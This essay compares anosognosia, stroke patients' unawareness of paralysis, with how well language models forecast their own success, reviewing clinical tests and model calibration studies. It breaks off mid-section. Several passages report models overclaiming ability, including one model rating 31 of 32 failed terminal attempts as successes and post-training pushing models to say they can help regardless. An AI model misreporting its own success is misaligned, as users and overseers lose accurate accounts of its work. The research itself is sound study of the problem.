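# Anosognosia and what language models know of their own deficits

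## What anosognosia is and why it is compared with language models

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit after brain damage. Its best-known form involves hemiplegia, paralysis of one side of the body, usually after a stroke. For example, a man with a paralyzed left arm tells his doctor that he can lift it. When the doctor asks him to raise both arms, he raises only the right one and insists that the left has gone up too. Gerstmann described this behavior in 1942, and McGlynn and Schacter (1989), in *Unawareness of deficits in neuropsychological syndromes*, still quoted his account as a general description of the condition.

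Denying paralysis and falsely claiming to have moved are separate errors, and a patient may make only one of them. For *The Phenomenology of Acute Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (2019), clinicians at a hospital in the Bronx examined 29 patients who had anosognosia after a recent right-hemisphere stroke. The examiner held up a hand, said "Grab my hand with your left hand", and then asked "Did you do it?" Nine patients claimed that they had, and two of them took it back when challenged. Thirteen admitted that nothing had moved, despite their anosognosia. When the task was to lift both arms, 12 of 24 patients claimed movement. Of 15 patients who acknowledged the paralysis at a later examination, four still claimed movements that had not taken place.

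### Origin, frequency and selectivity

The word "anosognosia" joins Greek elements for "without", "disease" and "knowledge". The French neurologist Joseph Babinski introduced it in 1914, at a meeting of the French Neurological Society, to describe two patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Others had already described people who did not notice that they had gone blind or lost the use of a limb; Azouvi and Peskine, in *Anosognosia and denial after right hemisphere stroke*, trace such reports back to 1885. One of Babinski's patients never mentioned her nearly complete paralysis. When told to move her left arm, she stayed still and silent, "just as if the request concerned someone else". Babinski excluded patients with dementia, and Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, credit that choice with defining the syndrome clearly. The patients he did include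 had minds that worked well in most respects, but they were wrong about one obvious fact. Clinicians have since extended the term to unawareness of blindness, memory loss, language disorders and many other deficits.

Estimates of how common anosognosia is depend heavily on how it is defined, and without an agreed criterion, published rates run from 7 to 77% (Karnath and Baier, *Anosognosia for hemiparesis and hemiplegia*). Hulbig (2026), in *The neurological implications of metacognition*, gives 10 to 18% of acute stroke patients with weakness on one side. That range goes back to Baier and Karnath (2004), who scored 128 patients on a standard four-point scale in *Incidence and diagnosis of anosognosia for hemiparesis revisited*. Patients get 0 if they mention the weakness unprompted, 1 if they acknowledge it when asked about their limbs, 2 if they acknowledge it only after a demonstration,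 and 3 if they never acknowledge it. Earlier studies had often counted a score of 1 as mild anosognosia, but 94% of the patients with that score had another complaint, such as slurred speech or a headache, and had mentioned that first. Excluding them lowers the rate to between 10 and 18%, both in this sample and in comparable earlier ones.

The measured rate also depends on when and how patients are assessed. In one series that Azouvi and Peskine tabulate, 32% of patients had anosognosia three days after the stroke, 18% after a week and 5% after six months. Left-hemisphere strokes often damage language, so an interview misses many of those patients. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) describes a comparison in which an interview found anosognosia in 10% of such patients and a test based on drawings found it in up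 to 40%. This gap is a reason for caution when estimating a rate of "unawareness" from a single question, whether the question is put to a patient or a machine.

Anosognosia can also be selective. McGlynn and Schacter describe a 76-year-old woman, first reported in 1937, who knew that her memory was badly impaired and her left arm was paralysed, but denied that her left leg was. Patients are more often aware of paralysis in the leg but not the arm, according to Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*. Among 206 patients with neglect (a failure to attend to one side of space), unawareness of paralysis correlated only weakly with unawareness of visual loss. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, takes this selectivity as a sign that the brain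 has at least partly separate monitors for different functions, and that damage can disable one and spare the rest.

### Denial, indifference and overconfidence

Babinski considered whether his patients were only pretending to be unaware of their deficits and concluded that they were not. A patient may also know of the deficit at some level but be unable to bear facing it. McGlynn and Schacter call this motivated denial, and they keep the word anosognosia for patients who are unable to become aware of the deficit. StatPearls' *Anosognosia*, a clinical reference article, adds a practical sign of psychological denial, which is that the patient may admit the deficit but play down its consequences and avoid treatment.

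Anosognosia is hard to distinguish from psychological denial in actual patients. Gainotti notes that some of Babinski's patients had dreaded paralysis for years before they seemed to ignore it, which suggests a motive for not acknowledging it. But if the condition were purely motivational, it is hard to explain why right-hemisphere strokes produce it more often than left-hemisphere ones, since the wish to be well should be just as strong after either. Neurologists still disagree about the cause.

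Babinski also coined the word "anosodiaphoria" for the condition of patients who acknowledge their paralysis but do not seem to mind it. *Caloric Vestibular Stimulation Reduces the Directional Bias in Representational Neglect* (Holé, Reilly and colleagues, 2020) describes a 69-year-old woman who conceded, after much questioning, that her arm did not move well, "but anyway I'm not left-handed". By then she more or less knew about the deficit but was not concerned by it. Simioni and colleagues treat such indifference as a mild form of anosognosia, whereas McGlynn and Schacter warn against equating the two. Keeping them separate is safer for a comparison with machines, because a model that admits an error in a cheerful tone has still reported it.

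Anosognosia also differs from ordinary overconfidence, which is the gap between the success rate a person predicts and the rate they achieve. Someone who expects to get 16 of 20 quiz questions right and gets 12 is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Healthy people are often overconfident, and so are language models. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an experiment in which researchers asked human volunteers and four models how well they would do at tasks such as trivia and predicting football results, and both groups tended to overestimate themselves. Anosognosia differs in two ways. First, a patient can be unaware of a deficit in one ability but realistic about their other abilities. Second, the unawareness can persist after a direct demonstration of the deficit, whereas few quiz-takers would insist that their wrong answers were right after seeing them marked. Aimola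 Davies, White and Davies describe patients who go on denying weakness in an arm after examiners show them that it has not risen as high as the other.

### How a language model produces an answer

Models misjudge what they can do, sometimes with bad results. Barkan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied this problem and concluded that a lack of awareness of their own capabilities hinders current agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps. Whether this resembles anosognosia depends on how a model comes to make false claims about its abilities.

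A language model is a neural network, a long series of calculations whose result depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. A sampling routine picks one and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again. If a user pastes in a timetabling puzzle and asks "Can you solve this?", "Yes" might get a probability of 0.9 and "No" 0.06, so the answer will usually begin with "Yes".

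The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. Three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. In practice, researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities, which ranks answers in the same order. Confidence calculated this way is called token-probability confidence. Stated confidence is what the model puts into words when someone asks. The two can differ, since a model can write "I am 95% sure" before an answer whose tokens have a joint probability of 0.36. Neither is necessarily the probability that the answer is correct. The 0.9 above is the probability that the next token is "Yes", not the probability that "Yes" is correct. A whole answer may also have a low probability only because there were many good ways to phrase it.

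The network computes these probabilities by passing the input through a series of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers, called internal activations, which the next layer uses. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, but the activations are computed anew for every input and can hold a great deal of information that never appears in the text.

To find out what information the activations hold, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one property from them. For the puzzles, they would record the activations just before the model answers "Yes", label each recording by whether the model went on to solve the puzzle, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for successes and low for failures. Then they would test the probe on puzzles not used in the fitting. If it predicts success there, the activations contained information about success before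 the attempt. The model might still not use that information, because the probe learned from labels the researchers supplied, and the network might not perform the same calculation.

In the first stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting model continues documents well but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further, in a stage known as post-training. They have it imitate sample conversations, and they use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more probable when human raters or automatic checks score them highly. Post-training also shapes how a model describes itself. If raters prefer a willing assistant, the model becomes more likely to say "Yes, I can help with that" when given a puzzle, whether or not it can solve it.

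### Three sources of a false self-report

Say the model answers "Yes" to each of 100 timetabling puzzles and solves 60 of them. Forty answers are false. What went wrong?

Perhaps nothing inside the model, when it answered, distinguished the puzzles it would solve from the ones it would fail. If so, a good probe would do no better than guessing, and a model allowed to skip puzzles would skip the solvable ones as often as the others. A patient who has just woken from a stroke and has not yet tried to move is in a similar position. He wrongly believes he can move his arm, and his brain does not yet have the information that would correct him.

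Another possible source is a readout failure, in which the information was present but did not reach the answer. In this case, the probe separates the 60 from the 40, or the model mostly skips the puzzles it would have failed, yet it answers "Yes" to all 100. Only this source resembles anosognosia with implicit knowledge, as in a patient who says he can walk but refuses to leave the wheelchair.

The remaining possibility is that something other than the information shaped the answer. In that case, the model outputs "Yes" because post-training rewarded willingness or because the user's wording encouraged agreement, and it would do so whatever its activations contained. Training includes extensive practice in giving expected replies. Patients can get similar practice on a smaller scale. Beccherle and colleagues warn that people who go through the same interview repeatedly may learn the expected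 replies, so that a correct answer no longer shows awareness.

A shaped report is hard to tell from a readout failure, because a probe may find a clear signal in either case. Researchers can help distinguish them by keeping the puzzles the same and changing the pressure to give a particular answer. They can reword the question so that "No" is equally acceptable, or ask for a prediction about an unnamed system given the same puzzle. If the answers now follow the signal, the information could reach the report all along, and something else was overriding it. If the answers don't follow the signal under any wording, a readout failure becomes the better explanation. The test is imperfect, because rewording a question also changes the activations, and a strong enough habit from post-training could persist under every wording the researchers try.

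All of this can also happen by chance. When the clinicians in the Bronx repeated their task on a later day with ten patients who had claimed movement, six gave a different answer. A model's answer can change within a minute, because sampling may produce "Yes" on one run and "No" on the next. A single mismatch between an answer and an action is therefore weak evidence of a dissociation, which here means a disagreement between two measures that keeps the same direction over many trials.

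Researchers have begun to apply the clinical term to models. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, stored models' weights at reduced numerical precision and tested whether the models could detect the change. They call the degradation a functional analogy to neurological damage. Their design includes the loss of an earlier ability, which most comparisons leave out. A stroke patient may believe he can lift his arm because he could before the stroke, but a model that fails a timetabling puzzle usually never had the ability to solve it.

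## How clinicians test whether patients know what they deny

Patients who deny that they are paralyzed usually stay in the hospital, go along with treatment and use a wheelchair, and clinicians have long suspected that some of them know more than they admit. Bottini, Magnani and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness*, quote an older observation that such patients usually do not object to being confined to bed. This is weak evidence that they know they are paralyzed, because hospital patients mostly do what the staff tell them, and a patient who believes he can walk may stay in bed just because a nurse asked him to.

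House and Hodges tried a more direct test in 1988. According to Besharati (2015), in *Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke*, they showed a woman with anosognosia photographs of people with and without motor disabilities. She could tell which people were disabled, and when asked who was most like her, she chose a patient in a wheelchair. But she may have based her choice on the wheelchair itself or the person's age. Better evidence would be a behavior that makes sense only for someone with one working arm.

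### One hand or two

In 1995 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered patients a choice between a one-handed task and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, that carried a larger reward. A patient who knows that his left arm is paralyzed should choose the one-handed task. The patients with anosognosia tended to choose the two-handed task, even after failing at it. Their choices matched their denials, so this test gave no evidence that they knew about the paralysis.

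Cocchini, Beschin and colleagues (2010), in *Explicit and implicit anosognosia or upper limb motor impairment*, compared what 30 patients with right-hemisphere damage said they could do with what they did. Patients first completed a questionnaire with drawings of everyday actions, rating how well they could do each one. Beccherle and colleagues explain that a caregiver rates the same actions, and the difference between the two ratings measures the patient's unawareness. Cocchini and colleagues also gave patients tasks that are easier with two hands but possible with one, and scored how patients approached them. Patients with anosognosia tended to start as if both hands worked. The two measures gave different results in some cases, and feedback affected them differently.

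When a patient's report and behavior come from separate tests, they may disagree because one test is harder than the other. *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness in patients* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2011) avoided this problem by taking both from the same task. The study tested 24 patients with the same severe paralysis, 12 who denied it and 12 who acknowledged it. The examiner showed each patient an object, such as a tea tray with six glasses on it, and asked how many hands the patient would use to pick it up and hold it level. If the patient said two, the examiner demonstrated the two-handed lift and then asked him to do it.

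People hold a tray of glasses at both ends when they lift it with two hands, but they have to hold it near the middle when they use only one, or the glasses slide off. The position of a patient's good hand therefore indicates whether he has prepared to lift with one hand or two, regardless of what he has just said. Moro and colleagues measured that position as a percentage of the object's length, with 0 at the right-hand end and 50 at the center. They presented each of five objects four times.

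The aware patients said they could use only one hand and gripped the objects at the center. The anosognosic patients said they could use both. Seven of them mostly gripped at the right-hand end, as their answers implied, and two of those seven always gripped the very end. The other five had averages above 25, the cut-off Moro and colleagues chose for implicit awareness. These five are the best evidence from grasping that someone can deny a paralysis and take account of it in the same few seconds.

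The evidence has some weak points. Four of the five patients had averages between 25 and 29, about halfway between a two-handed grip and a one-handed one. Only the fifth, who averaged 40, came close to the aware group, and he was the only anosognosic patient with damage to the left hemisphere. The count also depends on the object. Seven of the 12 patients would have passed the cut-off on the umbrella alone, but three would have passed on the saucepan alone. Moro and colleagues suspect that the longest objects drew some patients' attention to the left, which would move the hand toward the center even if the patients were unaware of their paralysis.

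Neglect could have the opposite effect, because a patient who ignores the left half of a tray might grip it at the right end. To check this, Moro and colleagues gave the task to five patients who had neglect but acknowledged their paralysis. All five gripped close to the center, with averages between 43 and 50, so neglect alone does not produce the grip at the end.

The one-handed grip could be just a habit. The patients had lived with the paralysis for three weeks to six months, and rehabilitation gives plenty of practice in picking things up with one hand. The individual data give this idea some support. The five patients who passed the cut-off were tested an average of 97 days after their strokes, compared with 58 days for the other seven, though with so few patients the difference may be due to chance.

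Even if the way a patient holds the tray is a habit, it carries information about the paralysis, because people with two working arms do not acquire it. *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* examines the traditional view that a self-deceived person believes something and its opposite at the same time. Knowing where to hold a tray is a more modest kind of knowledge, and falls well short of holding two contradictory beliefs.

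The aware patients gripped the tray at the center, even though they too had spent a lifetime carrying trays with two hands, so habit alone probably doesn't explain why the unaware patients gripped it at the end.

One patient seemed to show the reverse pattern. In an interview he scored 1 on an unawareness scale with a maximum of 23, so he acknowledged almost all of his deficits, but in the grasping task he reached for objects as if both hands worked. Moro and colleagues classify him as having verbal awareness without implicit awareness. However, he also said during the task that he could use both hands, so what he said then matched what he did, and both conflicted with his answers in the separate interview.

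In some patients, the mistake about the arm affects the control of movement as well as speech. Beccherle and colleagues describe an experiment in which patients tried to draw lines with the healthy hand and circles with the paralyzed one at the same time. The paralyzed hand did not move, but the healthy hand drew ovals because the intended circles interfered with its movement, an effect that would be hard to produce on purpose.

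### Finding out by trying

Moro and colleagues gave the same 12 patients a second test, for what they call emergent awareness, in which a patient denies the deficit until he tries to use the limb and then says that he can't. Patients attempted five two-handed actions, including clapping, dealing cards and tying a knot, and judged their ability before, during and after each attempt. They got 3 points for acknowledging the problem as soon as the examiner asked for the action, 2 for realizing it during the attempt, 1 for realizing it after failing, and 0 for insisting that all had gone well.

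The three highest scores were 14, 9 and 8 out of 15, and the other nine ranged from 1 to 7. Moro and colleagues attribute emergent awareness to the top three patients. But they set the cut-off at the upper quartile of the group's scores, so about a quarter of the patients were bound to pass it. The scores are more informative than the cut-off because they show that every patient acknowledged a problem at least once, although several did so only after failing.

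None of the top three was among the five patients with the one-handed grip. Across the group, scores on the two tests were negatively correlated (r = −0.68). The two patients who had gripped every object at the very end, and so had adjusted their hands the least, had the two highest scores for emergent awareness, meaning they were the quickest to correct what they said. With 12 patients the correlation is uncertain, but it gives no reason to treat the two kinds of awareness as one.

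A patient who says "I can't" after failing to clap may have only just discovered the deficit. Bottini and colleagues suggest that such patients deny it at first because they remember being able to move. Their explanation doesn't require patients to have known about the deficit while denying it.

Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004) found in *Anosognosia for plegia* that some patients were unaware of failed movements as they happened, while others noticed the failures but quickly forgot them. If a patient in the second group admits at ten o'clock that his arm did not move and denies at eleven that it is paralyzed, he has contradicted himself, but he may never have held both beliefs at once.

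### Words about paralysis

Other experiments test whether words about paralysis slow patients' responses. *Implicit Selective Attention* (Esposito, Palermo and colleagues, 2023) describes a small study by Nardone, Ward, Fotopoulou and Turnbull (2007) in which patients with anosognosia responded more slowly when a distracting word was related to hemiplegia than when it was neutral. In *Understanding motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Jenkinson and Fotopoulou (2010) interpret the slowing as a sign of implicit awareness.

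But words about paralysis are unpleasant, and unpleasant words may slow anyone down. The brain can react to emotional material without the person being aware of it. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, describes brain-scanning studies in which emotional faces activated the right amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, even though masking images kept people from consciously seeing the faces. So a patient could respond slowly to "paralyzed" because the word is threatening, without connecting it to his own arm.

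Fotopoulou, Pernigo and colleagues (2010), in *Implicit awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, designed their experiment to deal with this objection. They tested 14 patients with left-sided paralysis, seven of whom had anosognosia. Each patient had to complete short sentences without using the obvious ending. Given a sentence like "He could no longer lift his left ...", the patient had to avoid saying "arm". The sentences were about paralysis, other unpleasant subjects or neutral subjects. Compared with the aware patients, those with anosognosia were slower on the sentences about paralysis than on the other unpleasant ones. Six of the seven showed this pattern individually. When the patients with anosognosia rated how far the same sentences applied to them, they denied that the ones about paralysis did.

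The comparison with other unpleasant sentences makes it unlikely that the delay was a general reaction to bad news. Six out of seven is also a much higher proportion than the five out of 12 who passed the grasping test. But the aware patients knew that they were paralyzed, and the sentences about paralysis did not slow them in the same way, so the delay can't be a direct measure of knowledge. It might come from the effort of keeping the knowledge out of mind, roughly as a theory of denial would predict. It might also come from weeks of disagreeing with doctors about the arm, which could make paralysis a sensitive subject for a patient who sincerely believes that the doctors are wrong.

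The grasping test does not have this problem, because patients who openly acknowledge their paralysis also grip the tray near the middle. An anosognosic patient who does the same is behaving like patients who know they are paralyzed.

### Asking about someone else

A different approach is to ask patients verbally about someone else's ability as well as their own. Marcel and colleagues asked 64 stroke patients with paralysis on one side to rate, from 0 to 10, how well they could do things like tie a knot in their present state, compared with their normal ability. The patients also rated how well the examiner could do these things if the examiner were in their present state. Some patients overestimated their own ability but not the examiner's.

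The question about the examiner never mentions paralysis, so a patient who gives the examiner a 1 has to work out for himself what "your present state" involves. His answer is right only if he takes his useless arm into account. It also shows that he understands the scale and knows that tying a knot takes two hands. He may take the phrase as a hint that something is wrong with him, but both versions of the question include it, so the hint alone can't explain why the answers differ.

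Most patients do not show this effect. According to Besharati, between 15% and 50% of the anosognosic patients with right-hemisphere damage overestimated more when asked about themselves than about another person. The rest rated both people similarly. Most of them may have no more accurate knowledge to reveal, or this form of question may not elicit it.

Where the effect does occur, pride is another possible cause. A patient who knows he is paralyzed might find it easier to admit the limitation when the question is about the examiner. In the same study, men overestimated their ability to drive more often than women did, which looks more like vanity than a fault in monitoring the body. Some patients also gave odd explanations of how they would manage a two-handed task, such as "I should use a robot", though a person with two working arms would not need one. Marcel and colleagues think that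 such answers imply some awareness of the paralysis. The answers don't establish whether the patient is unable or unwilling to acknowledge it.

Besharati and colleagues (2022), in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, tested 17 patients with anosognosia and 17 who were equally paralyzed but aware of it. They asked each question in two ways, such as whether the patient could move his left arm as normal and whether the physiotherapist would think he could. The patients with anosognosia judged themselves more accurately when they answered from the physiotherapist's point of view. In an earlier version of the experiment in Besharati's thesis, their median unawareness score fell from 59 out of 100 to 46. The aware patients scored 5 and 8, which was not a reliable difference.

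A score of 46 is still far from 8, so the change of perspective recovered only a small part of the missing awareness. The wording also allows an explanation that does not apply to the question Marcel and colleagues asked. A patient may remember the physiotherapist telling him that his arm is paralyzed and report that opinion correctly while thinking it is nonsense. His answer would then show only that he knows the physiotherapist's opinion. To count as implicit knowledge of the paralysis, the answer would have to draw on something about his own arm.

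The improvement is unlikely to come from being unusually good at taking another person's point of view. *Mentalizing the body* (Besharati et al., 2016) compared 15 patients with anosognosia, 15 stroke patients without anosognosia and 15 healthy people on tasks that required this skill. In the version of this work in Besharati's thesis, the patients with anosognosia did worse than both other groups on these tasks, although they passed simpler tests of understanding that other people can have false beliefs.

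Patients are often better at recognizing paralysis in someone else than in themselves. In the second experiment of the 2022 study, they watched a video of an actor in a wheelchair who failed to move the left arm and leg. According to the thesis, their median unawareness score was 24 when they judged the actor and 53 when they judged themselves. Besharati also used short stories in which either "you" or another person had had a stroke. Of 19 patients with anosognosia, 15 understood the stories better when they were about the other person.

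However, many patients do not recognize paralysis in others. Moro and colleagues asked their patients about a paralyzed person sitting in front of them. Four were unaware only of their own deficits, while seven also misjudged the other person's. Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran (1996) tested three patients, and two denied that another paralyzed patient had a disability.

A patient who spots a stranger's paralysis shows that he understands what paralysis is and can recognize it when he sees it, but not that he knows about his own. This helps answer the objection that patients misunderstand the questions. Beccherle and colleagues describe a test that also helps answer it, using pairs of drawings that each show one everyday task done with one hand and another done with both. Patients judged the difficulty of the tasks as accurately as healthy people did, but 31% of the 73 brain-damaged people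 tested answered wrongly when asked which task would be easier for them in their current condition.

### Conditions for a convincing dissociation

A few of these patients probably have information about their paralysis that they leave out when asked, but many show no sign of having any. Larger samples support treating implicit and explicit awareness separately. Beccherle and colleagues describe a 40-item test, given to 131 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, in which the items on each kind of awareness formed a separate statistical factor. But that result concerns differences between patients. To show that a particular patient knows what he denies, an experiment has to meet five conditions, which are the same for any system that can describe its own abilities.

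1. The researchers measure the deficit independently of what the patient says about it. This is easy with a paralyzed arm, which an examiner can watch. It is harder with abilities that vary from one attempt to the next, because a patient who claims to be able to do something may sometimes be right.

2. The patient denies the deficit when asked about it. One denial is not enough, because the same patient may answer differently on another occasion, as several did in the Bronx.

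3. A second measure varies with the deficit itself. People who have the deficit and know about it should score differently on this measure from people who don't have it. The grip on the tray is a good candidate, since a one-handed lift needs a different grip from a two-handed one. The delay on sentences about paralysis is a weaker one, because all 14 patients were paralyzed and the ones who knew it were not slowed in the same way.

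4. Both measures concern the same deficit at the same time. Some patients acknowledge their paralysis but deny its practical consequences, as Langer and Bogousslavsky point out. Such a patient may admit in an interview that his arm is paralyzed and then claim that he can deal cards, but these are answers to two different questions. The grasping task meets this condition because the patient says how many hands he will use on the tray and then picks up the same tray.

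5. The researchers exclude simpler explanations, especially caution, response bias and cues in the question. A patient who avoids a two-handed task may avoid anything unfamiliar, so the researchers should include tasks that the paralysis does not affect and check that he attempts those normally. A patient who says yes to everything will appear to deny his paralysis. The questionnaire that Cocchini and colleagues used guards against this by including actions that are impossible for anyone, such that a yes reveals an implausible way of answering. And if a new wording produces a better answer, the researchers need to check that the wording did not supply it. For instance, they could put the question about the examiner "in your present state" to patients with two working arms, who should give him a 10.

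## Can models forecast which tasks they will fail?

Researchers can ask a model how likely it is to succeed before each of a thousand tasks, then have it attempt the task and check the result. The model's estimate is an in-advance forecast. Kadavath and colleagues studied such forecasts in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), but Barkan and colleagues point out that the early work used only single-step tasks. Newer experiments include software repair, command-line work and open problems in mathematics. Most of them find that models succeed much less often than they predict. Where researchers also compared forecasts across tasks, the forecasts were usually somewhat higher for tasks the model went on to solve.

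### How to score a forecast

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It forecasts a 0.9 chance of success on five of them and solves four. It forecasts 0.7 on the other five and solves one.

Its overconfidence, the mean forecast minus the success rate, is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points.

To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group tasks with similar forecasts, find the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the gap is 0.1 for the tasks at 0.9 and 0.5 for the tasks at 0.7, so the ECE is 0.30. This equals the overconfidence score because the forecasts are too high in both groups. If they were too high in one group and too low in the other, the errors would partly cancel in the overconfidence score but not in the ECE.

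The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster would score 0. Each of the four successes forecast at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the total, and the failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. The success at 0.7 adds 0.09, and each of the four failures at 0.7 adds 0.49. The total for the ten tasks is 2.90, so the score is 0.29.

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Five successes and five failures make 25 pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 16 pairs, the forecasts tie in eight, and the failure has the higher forecast in one. The AUROC is therefore (16 + 4)/25 = 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

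This model's forecasts rank the tasks well by difficulty but get its overall success rate wrong. The table compares them with two other sets of forecasts for the same ten tasks, assuming the same outcomes.

| Forecasts for the two groups | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

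The forecasts in the last row contain no information about which tasks the model will fail, yet they beat those in the first row on every score except AUROC. The middle row shows the first row's forecasts with 0.3 subtracted from each, which removes the overconfidence without changing the ranking.

Models with the same score on one measure can differ on others. On *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the same Brier score, 0.103, but Gemini was right more often (83% against 76%) and Claude had the smaller calibration error (0.069 against 0.086).

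The clinical discrepancy score, the gap between a patient's ratings and a carer's or examiner's, is closest to overconfidence. Both measure only whether the ratings are too high or too low overall. A patient who rates himself three points too high on every action has a large discrepancy score, even if he ranks the actions in the right order. But a carer's rating is an opinion and may be wrong, whereas most of the tasks below have automatic tests that a solution passes or fails.

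### Forecasts for coding tasks

Barkan and colleagues showed models 1,140 short Python problems from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. For each problem, they told the model not to solve it and asked for the probability that it would succeed in a single attempt. Separately, they had the model write the code. They turned off reasoning in models that can reason privately before answering, because these models could otherwise have solved the problem before forecasting the result.

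All the models were overconfident, but most ranked their tasks by likelihood of success better than chance (an AUROC above 0.5). The Claude models with greater general ability were less overconfident and seemed to rank their tasks better. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, although several ranked their tasks better than most of the Claude models did. Models that are better at a task are therefore not reliably better at forecasting whether they will succeed at it.

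The models' forecasts were too high even though the instructions warned that failing after a confident forecast would be "a very costly mistake". If models forecast high only because training has rewarded a willing tone, such a warning should lower their forecasts. Barkan and colleagues did not report a version without the warning, so it may have done so, but not by enough to remove the overconfidence.

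### Forecasts in the middle of a task

A patient who denies his paralysis sometimes admits it once he tries to clap. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models also correct their forecasts once they attempt a task. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a reported fault in a software project. The model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and after each one it forecast its chance of eventually succeeding. They told the model that accurate forecasts mattered more than success on the task.

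They tested five OpenAI models and five Claude models, and most did not forecast better as the work went on, contrary to expectation. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at ranking their tasks by likelihood of success after submitting a solution than after the first tool call. The Sonnet models' rankings improved early and then became worse than they had been at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve and slowly on the tasks they would fail, so their confidence on the failed tasks gradually caught up. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

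This resembles a patient who goes on denying his paralysis after a failed attempt to move, but the patient has far clearer evidence of failure, because he can see that his left hand has not moved. The model has no access to the tests that decide whether its repair works, and a successful repair would also involve a long series of sensible-looking edits. In the same researchers' contract experiment, where models were told of each failure, some lowered their forecasts, though none lowered them enough.

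Confidence predicts failure better when the task itself shows whether the work has succeeded. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer hard questions, most of which needed long web searches, and state their confidence at every step. The mean AUROC was no higher than 0.60 halfway through and 0.85 at the end. Final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in runs that ended with a correct answer, and 6 points below it in runs that ended with a wrong one.

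In one of their examples, a model had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence dropped from 70% to 55% over four unproductive searches, rose to 85% when it opened a page about Francis Bartels, and reached 95% when it confirmed the answer. On a search question like this, the model can check a candidate against the clues. Software repairs often provide no such evidence, which may be why the Sonnet models' confidence kept rising on tasks they were failing. This explanation is not certain, because the two studies also used different models. The 0.85 also measures how well a model judges a finished answer, which is easier than forecasting.

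### The same forecast for different abilities

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, October 2026) compared models' forecasts with their success on tasks carried out by typing commands into a terminal. The tasks came from two benchmarks, TBLite with 100 tasks and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 89. Before seeing the working environment, each model estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. Each model then attempted every task up to 32 times. Repeated attempts matter because a model that fails once may still be able to do the task.

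| Model | TBLite: success rate | TBLite: overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: success rate | Terminal-Bench 2.1: overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

The two TBLite columns add up to the models' average forecasts, which are about 86%, 77% and 80%. The forecasts span 9 points, while the success rates span 31. So the models differ in overconfidence mainly because they differ in ability, which their forecasts hardly reflect.

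The two small models are especially useful to compare because Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The training raised success on TBLite by 13 points, while the average forecast fell slightly. On the harder benchmark, success rose by 10 points and the forecast fell by about 7. A stroke patient with anosognosia loses an ability without lowering his opinion of himself, whereas this model gained ability without raising its forecasts. The new forecasts were more accurate, but only because performance had moved closer to them.

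The same pattern appears on individual tasks. On a task involving a web server with access tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. Qwen3.5-9B's forecast was more accurate on another task, where it gave itself an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts. Its later scoring of those attempts was much less accurate than its forecast. When the researchers showed it the logs, it rated 31 of the 32 attempts as successes.

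Suvarna and colleagues measured how far forecasts were from results, but not how well the forecasts ranked the tasks. They also tested only three models, two of them far weaker than the best systems of 2026.

### A frontier model and open problems

A stronger model was worse at predicting its overall success rate, though on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, choosing only ones it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. In August 2026 the model gave its probability of settling each one, then worked on them until the start of September. Removing problems that were already solved or badly stated left 87.

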